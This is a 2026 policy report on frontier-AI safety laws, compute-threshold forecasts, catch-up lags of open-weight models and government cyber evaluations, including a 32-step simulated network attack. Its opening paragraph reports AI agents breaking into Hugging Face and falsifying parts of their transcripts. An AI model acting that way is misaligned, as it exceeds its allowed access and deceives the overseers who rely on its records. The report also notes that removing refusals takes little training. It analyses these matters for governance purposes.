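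OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the incident did not clearly meet any of these conditions. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents falsified small parts of some transcripts, so a lawyer could argue that they deceived their developer, but the lawyer would also have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The law will probably miss many smaller warnings, since it does not clearly cover the most serious known incident of 2026.

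*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and provides for collecting evidence that lawmakers can use later.

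The report finds that important choices are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The report is guidance for officials, so it cannot settle whether companies have complied.

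SB 53's "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification. The law lets officials receive reports and the Attorney General sue, but it does not itself give any agency the power to test a model. The state also depends heavily on what companies choose to put in their summaries. Ziosi and the other authors have relevant expertise, though some have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

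### New York and Illinois

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones that match industry practice have become law. New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions of "catastrophic risk," "frontier model" and "large developer," so a company can more easily write one framework for all three states.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains how an amendment brought New York's law closer to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter in places. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach.

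From January 2027, large developers must also register before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. To register, a company files a statement that identifies its main owners and contact people. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. However, the state will publish a list of registered companies, so outsiders can see which developers accept that the law applies to them. The regulator can also write further rules on reporting without a new law.

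Illinois went furthest by requiring an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one, and that New York's law also lacks whistleblower protection. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

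The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed requires a framework only from 1 January 2028. It also sets out how the audits work. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking copies. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

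The audit should catch a company that promises tests and never runs them. The auditor can also look into misleading statements about risk, because the law bans them in the same section. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the company's thresholds are sensible or the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company could pass by faithfully following a lax framework.

### China

China mainly regulates how AI is used. Binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services for the public, and companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Much of this regulation concerns illegal or politically sensitive content. The generative AI rules exempt systems that a company doesn't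 offer to the public, so they don't cover loss of control during development.

A Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It lists loss of control and help with weapons as risks and recommends ways to manage them. But it is only guidance, and it doesn't impose duties when a model reaches a given level of capability or training compute. A company could follow all of China's binding rules on AI services offered to the public without testing whether its model can help build a weapon.

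Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe must follow the AI Act. Arab 48 reports that some Chinese companies received the Commission's August requests, and KIRO 7 names DeepSeek among the developers the AI Office will monitor.

### Voluntary agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies have since agreed deadlines with the White House task force. They are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, then internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has announced what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

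The Dumfries House Principles followed in December, after King Charles III invited companies and others to talks in Scotland. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. LaCasse says it is unclear whether they are binding.

The White House accord is easier to check than the other agreement, because outsiders can see whether a company has appointed an evaluator by a given date. Both agreements mainly involve companies that already have frameworks, so they do little about developers only now approaching the frontier.

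### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by late November 2026. Several pending bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

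Anthropic has written its own bill, which it was presenting to lawmakers in October. It would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the government could also block the release of a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. Anthropic declined to say how lawmakers had received the bill, and the Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.

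The damage figures are close to California's, but the power to block a release would be new in American law. The word "imminently" could make that power hard to use. Testers can't safely prove that a model would help someone build a working weapon, so a regulator might struggle to show imminent danger before anyone had used the model. Amodei's later proposal isn't limited to releases.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published a separate plan in December. LaCasse reports that it calls for a standalone AI regulator, mandatory safety disclosures and human oversight. Congress will probably have to choose between this kind of regulator and a lighter system in which companies mainly report on themselves.

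A federal law could either strengthen or weaken the existing rules. CSIS notes that the US government wants a national framework that would override the "patchwork" of state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress adopted a weak standard and overrode the states, the Illinois audit requirement for large developers could end before the first audit took place.

### How the rules apply to a growing company

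None of the three state laws applies to a company with $200 million in annual revenue and a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the company offers that model in the EU, however, it has all the duties that come with systemic risk, because the model is at three times the EU's compute threshold. Its maximum fine is €15 million, since that is more than 3% of its revenue (about $6 million). The fine could therefore exceed 7% of its revenue, a larger share than a much larger company would face.

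Suppose the company then spends another 8 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning for the same model. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the company a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. It has to publish basic information about its new models, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a framework. The main civil penalties for ignoring these duties do not apply to it, because all three laws reserve them for large developers. In California, safety employees who suffer retaliation can still sue it.

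If revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, the company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. All three states immediately require it to have a framework, and New York and Illinois also require it to register. Illinois's requirement to hire an auditor begins 90 days later, on 31 March.

If instead the company's revenue grew to $6 billion and its training compute stayed at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it still would not have to publish a framework in any of the three states.

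### Who falls outside every rule

A company in the example's original position could avoid all four laws by staying out of the European market. Any developer whose models stay below 10^25 FLOP also has no catastrophic-risk duties under these laws, unless the Commission decides that one of its models is dangerous enough to include. Both exemptions rest on the assumption that less compute means less danger, and that assumption becomes less reliable as developers get more capability from the same compute.

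The laws also leave a gap for companies that modify someone else's open-weight model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it "has used, or intends to use", so a company that makes small changes to another firm's model probably doesn't qualify. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Yet undoing a model's refusals can take very little training, so someone could make an open-weight model much more dangerous with far too little compute to come under either law.

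California's legislature expected some of these problems. It found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Its instructions favour tests that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria make it easier to keep basing the definitions on compute and revenue than to base them on dangerous capabilities, which a developer can measure only after at least some training.

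## How many companies will train models at this scale, and when?

The latest list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, compiled by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI in June 2025, has 33 models from 12 companies. One forecast from the same year is for about 165 such models by the end of 2028, and another suggests similarly fast growth in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

Nobody seems to have forecast the number of companies. A rough conversion gives 27 to 55 companies with models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 13 to 27 with models above 10^26. The number of companies training the very largest models will probably stay much smaller.

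### Dividing up the world's training compute

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) project how much compute all developers together will use for training each year. They assume what share goes to the largest training run, divide the rest among smaller models, and count the models above each threshold. They allow for uncertainty in the inputs, so the result is a range.

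A simplified example with invented numbers shows why such counts rise quickly. Suppose developers spend 10^28 FLOP on training in one year:

- The largest run takes 10% of the total, or 10^27 FLOP.
- Ten runs of 4 × 10^26 FLOP take 40%.
- Fifty runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP take 20%.
- Small models take the remaining 30%.

Eleven of these models are above 10^26 FLOP. The next year, total compute quadruples and developers divide it in the same proportions, so every run is four times as large. Each model in the group of fifty now uses 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of new models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 11 to 61, even though no developer's share of compute has grown.

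Kumar and Manning also forecast that each year will add more models above a fixed threshold than the year before. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148.

The forecast assumes what share of all training compute the largest run takes, and this limits how many developers can train at that size in the same year. At most two can if the share is half, and at most 20 can if it is 5%. Because this limit follows from an assumption, the forecast can't be evidence that more developers will train at the largest scale.

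### Extrapolating money, models and clustering

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) came out about a month later and starts with the largest run instead of the total. The method has four steps:

1. Project the size of the largest training run from the money spent on its hardware, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run.
2. Project how many notable models developers will publish each year. A notable model is one that advances the state of the art, attracts many citations or users, costs a lot to train or matters historically.
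3. Spread those models across different sizes, following the pattern since 2010, and adjust for how many cluster within a factor of ten of the largest run.
4. Draw models at random from that spread and count those above the threshold.

Epoch AI assumes that the largest cluster at the start of 2025 cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, including its share of servers and networking, that buys about 83,000 chips. If each chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second for 100 days, a training run on all of them would use about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. For comparison, Grok-3, which xAI released that February, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

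The median scenario continues past trends, while the other two are meant as plausible extremes.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
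| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative column is the most informative. It covers the case where investment stalls after developers finish the clusters already under construction, and only one or two companies keep spending at that level. Even then, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows sixfold in three years, because training runs of that size become common.

The aggressive scenario is harder to believe. It would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, whereas forecasts of total AI power demand that year centre on about 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI calls this "plausible but unlikely". The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts, which is a lot but within those forecasts. Epoch AI had already lowered the spending in both scenarios because its first versions needed too much power.

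Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. By comparison, developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024, or about 24 over the year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The predictions were respectable for a period in which large language models came to dominate the field, but the forecasts for 2030 could still have sizeable errors.

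The two forecasts differ mainly in timing. Epoch AI's median forecast reaches 80 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2028, and Kumar and Manning's reaches 81 about a year later. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

Both counts also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts only training runs that start from scratch, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 reasoning model built on it count as one. Epoch AI also misses many models that aren't notable. Among models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the leading ones, the true number could be at least four times its projection. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP would be about that far behind the frontier by 2030, so the projection of 235 models may be too low.

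### Comparing the forecasts with current counts

Kumar and Manning's forecast for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP looks reasonable. Going from 33 models in June 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028 would take about three new models a month, up from two a month in 2024. Reaching 103, the bottom of their interval, would take slightly fewer a month than in 2024. These comparisons assume that both sources count models in the same way.

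Few models have published training compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is speculative, and the accompanying notes give a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may fall below the threshold. A third model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These three are far fewer than the roughly 30 models that the median scenario projects for the start of 2027.

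The forecast may still be right, but developers have largely stopped publishing the information needed to check it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about the first model above 10^27 FLOP, notes that the exact training compute of frontier models is often proprietary. Grok 4 was the largest known training run when the question opened in September 2025. A year later, Epoch AI still named it as the largest, while reporting that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Either that growth stopped abruptly or the leading companies have trained larger models without saying so.

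The second explanation is much more likely, given how many chips these companies have. Under the assumptions above, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 23,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. Even SpaceXAI could have done such a run with less than 4% of its capacity.

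These companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, so having enough capacity to train models at this scale doesn't mean they have done so. But if each of the five had trained six such models by the start of 2027, that would make 30 models without any new company joining them.

When a developer publishes too little about a language model, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch AI labels the records in its wider database by reliability, and even a "likely" figure may be ten times too high or too low.

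### Why models are not companies

A company that trains large models usually trains several. The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP come from twelve developers:

| Country | Developers, with number of models | Models in total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection AI (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
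| France | Mistral AI (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33. The published estimates above 10^26 FLOP include only xAI and, less certainly, Anthropic, both American companies.

These counts are uncertain for companies near the threshold. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is on the list because of one model at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small error could remove it. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are under the threshold but can't rule out. One is Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Including it would make Kuaishou the thirteenth developer on the list. The list is also about 18 months old and doesn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, any of which may have passed the threshold since.

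METR also counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, but only six companies are on both lists: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The other six with frameworks, such as Naver and Cohere, have no model on the compute list. Half of the companies on the compute list (Inflection, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei, Mistral and Aramco) had no framework in METR's count. So the gap between training large models and publishing a framework existed before any of the forecast growth.

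Estimating the number of companies from a forecast of models requires guessing how many models each company will have trained. The table uses the medians for the end of 2028.

| Models per company | Companies above 10^25 FLOP (165 models) | Companies above 10^26 FLOP (81 models) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 27 |
| 6 | About 27 | About 13 |
| 10 | About 16 | About 8 |

The current average is 2.75 models per company, close to the first row. It will probably rise, because the count is cumulative and the leaders keep training more models. OpenAI trained its eight in little more than two years. But new companies pull the average down, since each starts with one model.

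The number of models also varies between companies, which an average doesn't show. If the five leading developers have each trained ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, they account for 50 of the 81. If every other company has trained two, the remaining 31 models come from about 15 companies, for a total of about 20 companies. The same method at 10^25 FLOP, with 15 models for each leader and two for every other company, gives 50 companies.

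"Dozens of companies" is therefore a fair inference above 10^25 FLOP, where there would be about 27 companies even if each trained six models. It is much less certain above 10^26 FLOP, where the American state laws begin to apply. Given the uncertainty in both the forecast and the number of models per company, there could be anywhere from about 7 companies above that level (45 models at six each) to about 49 (148 models at three each).

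No published forecast seems to directly answer how many companies will train models at this scale, or when. Epoch AI lists the number of developers as a subject for future work. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether any American organisation, and whether any non-American one, will pass 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. One company in each group would be enough for a yes to both parts, so the answers won't show how many companies will pass that threshold.

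Official counts may arrive first. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to join New York's register, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but the register will leave out the smaller companies that a forecast of new entrants mainly concerns. Developers' notifications to the European Commission would give a fuller count, though the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives no total.

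### Is the frontier itself spreading?

A threshold can be fixed, such as 10^26 FLOP, or it can rise as the largest runs grow, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. In the invented example above, the number of new models over the fixed threshold rose from 11 to 61 in a year, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run was 11 in both years.

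Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run each year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 is 11. Fifteen such models a year would come from five companies if each trained three, or from 15 companies if each trained one. Neither would be a dramatic change. On the June 2025 list, the models with a numerical compute estimate of at least a tenth of Grok-3's came from five companies: xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

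This forecast of a stable frontier is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kumar and Manning had to assume what share of total training compute goes to the largest run, and that assumption largely determines how many other runs can be close to it in size. Epoch AI found that the number of models near the largest run had grown by about 11% a year since 2010, but it describes the trend as weak. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 models to 56, and the high end would mean that the frontier had spread widely.

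The cost of hardware is a better reason to expect a small group. In the median scenario, the largest run of 2030 would use $200 billion of hardware, and a run a tenth that size would still need about $20 billion. But the 23,000 chips for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $830 million at current prices. Epoch AI expects each dollar to buy about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, which would lower that cost to about $225 million after five years. Renting the chips for 100 days would cost even less, so many companies and governments could afford a run of that size.

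Some evidence suggests that computing power is available outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. However, much of the rest is used for other work, such as recommending videos or serving cloud customers. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A new developer that can't afford its own chips will often have to rent them from one of these companies, some of which would also be its competitors.

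The clearest growth is below the frontier. The OECD finds that the number of AI developers and providers has risen despite high entry costs. In June 2026, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 21 national projects training models from scratch below the frontier, more than double an earlier count. It also concludes that only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and money to develop competitive frontier models. In Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

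So the number of companies above a fixed threshold can grow quickly while only a few train models at the frontier. A relative threshold appeals to a regulator with limited staff, which could examine 14 to 16 models a year but perhaps not 100. But a model doesn't become less dangerous because somebody else has trained a larger one. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it will reach about 6 × 10^28 after three years. A company that then trains its first model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be using about 1/300 of the leader's compute, far below any relative threshold. Its model would still have more training compute than almost any model on the 2025 list, and the company would probably get more capability from that compute than the leaders did in 2025.

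## How fast do dangerous capabilities reach companies behind the leaders?

In 2026, tests of general ability and hacking put the best open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for help with biological weapons. A company that trains its own model with far less compute than the leaders may have to wait longer. The extra wait depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls, and estimates range from about a factor of 3 per year to a factor of 60.

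### How followers catch up

Most followers have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers can partly make up for this by using their compute more efficiently.

Companies behind the leaders can look for better algorithms or training data. A company with few chips has good reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, while a leader may not want to risk a huge training run on one. But finding such ideas takes experiments, which use more of a developer's compute than final training runs do. The leaders can also pay more for talent: junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI concludes that the search for better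 algorithms and data may well favour the leaders.

Cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability, but they don't close the gap between companies because the leaders benefit too. If computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects, each dollar will buy about 2.2 times as much after three years.

A company that copies published methods avoids much of the work of discovering them. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, used an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three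 months for a new training run, and the leaders can copy followers' ideas too.

A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method often called distillation. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to improve several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of maths problems, against 97.3% for R1. On harder competition problems, a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, against R1's 79.8%, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way.

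Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, can be enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens that way. Epoch AI tentatively thinks distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it, partly because a follower still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

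Starting from an open-weight model is much quicker, because the company gets the model's abilities on the day of release and pays only for the changes it makes. Stealing a leader's weights would be quicker still, since the thief would not have to wait for a follower to catch up and publish its own. The thief would need enough chips to run the model, but not to train it. The lags below come from models that developers released themselves, so they don't measure how fast theft could spread a capability.

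### Measuring the lag

Open-weight models lagged the leading models in general capabilities by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

The length of the lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was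 five months older, had scored 153.5. K2.6 can count as level with Gemini 3 Pro under the 5% rule, but not under the stricter one.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore a fairly low estimate of how far behind the followers were.

The main source on hacking is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest needed a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months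 before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier than itself.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, which requires longer planning. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not a leading model for hacking. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

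The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reached a compatible view, finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
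| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The general lag grew slightly, but AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed. The longer hacking lag that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, and comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Still, every figure for 2026 is well under a year.

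AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A developer that trains its models intensively on programming could be close behind the leaders in hacking and much further behind in biology, or the other way round. AISI also doubts that its results predict how quickly open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

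### How quickly does the compute requirement fall?

The lags above are for the strongest followers. A weaker company that wants to train its own model has to wait until it can afford the compute, and better algorithms and data reduce how much it needs.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates a much faster fall for companies behind the leaders. For each of a series of scores on a general index of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any model before them. The slope of the line shows how quickly the compute requirement fell. The median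 across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

Suppose a model with a given capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. The table applies each rate to that figure, along with 10 times a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. As before, each H100 chip is assumed to do 500 trillion useful operations a second, so today's run would need about 116,000 of them for 100 days.

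| Fall per year | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | H100s for a 100-day run after three years | Months until it takes less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 4,300 | 43 |
| 10 times | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 | 116 | 20 |
| 16 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 28 | 17 |
| 60 times | 8.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^21 | Less than 1 | 11 |

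At $36,000 per chip, the hardware for today's run costs about $4.2 billion. Even at the slowest rate, it would cost about $154 million after three years, or about $70 million if chips also improve as Epoch AI expects. At 10 times a year, a university department could afford the run. The rate in the last row is not believable over three years, because it would let someone with a single chip train a model as capable as Grok 4.

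The evidence for the fast rates is also uneven. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the results for individual scores range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, and some rest on only two or three models. The author forecast a rate of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both models and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong. His other objections seem stronger. Newer models may do well on benchmarks because their developers trained them to, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which a measure of training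 compute doesn't include. He still agreed that threefold a year is too low for companies catching up.

Epoch AI's best guess has an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year. Epoch AI is cautious about the estimate because, if efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two models' designs aren't different enough to explain that. It suggests that much of the gain came from better data, including data generated by other models, and that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment, switching from an older design to the Transformer, which modern language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 in a run of 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

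Both explanations matter for followers. A company can distil a capability only after someone else has built it, so the fastest savings can help it catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. And a company with a small budget may not get the full benefit of methods that work best at large scale.

Epoch AI's data on individual models still suggest that catching up can be very quick. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index, slightly above the 147.4 of Grok 4, which was less than seven months older. Moonshot trained it with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 1/86 of the estimate for Grok 4. This ratio exaggerates the trend, because the Grok 4 estimate is speculative and Epoch AI thinks the model was inefficient for its size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, is a fairer comparison. Three months later, DeepSeek matched its score with an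 updated R1 that took about an eighth as much compute.

On these estimates, Kimi K2.5 and R1 are both below the EU's compute threshold, so a company behind the leaders can match a recent leader without automatically taking on the EU's safety duties.

### The 32-step network attack

One of AISI's simulated networks, called "The Last Ones", can be used to track a single dangerous capability from one developer to the next. The network has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the model initial access to the network and lets it process up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

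Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026. At least two other developers' models have completed it since, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within weeks and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July.

| Model | Developer | Release | Completed attempts out of 10 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | 3, then 6 for a newer version | 22 for the first version |
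| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 3 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | June 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |

The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from AISI. The institute took GPT-5.5's success as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two leading companies reached the same point at almost the same time, so a company at the front cannot count on a lead of even a few months.

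AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models by then. K3's one success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of its true success rate. If that rate were 30%, K3 would still have had about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once.

The average number of steps is a better guide to the lag than the first completed attack. Measured by the first completed attack, Moonshot was about three months behind Anthropic, but K3's average was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than five months older. K3 could occasionally do what Mythos Preview did, but it was much less reliable.

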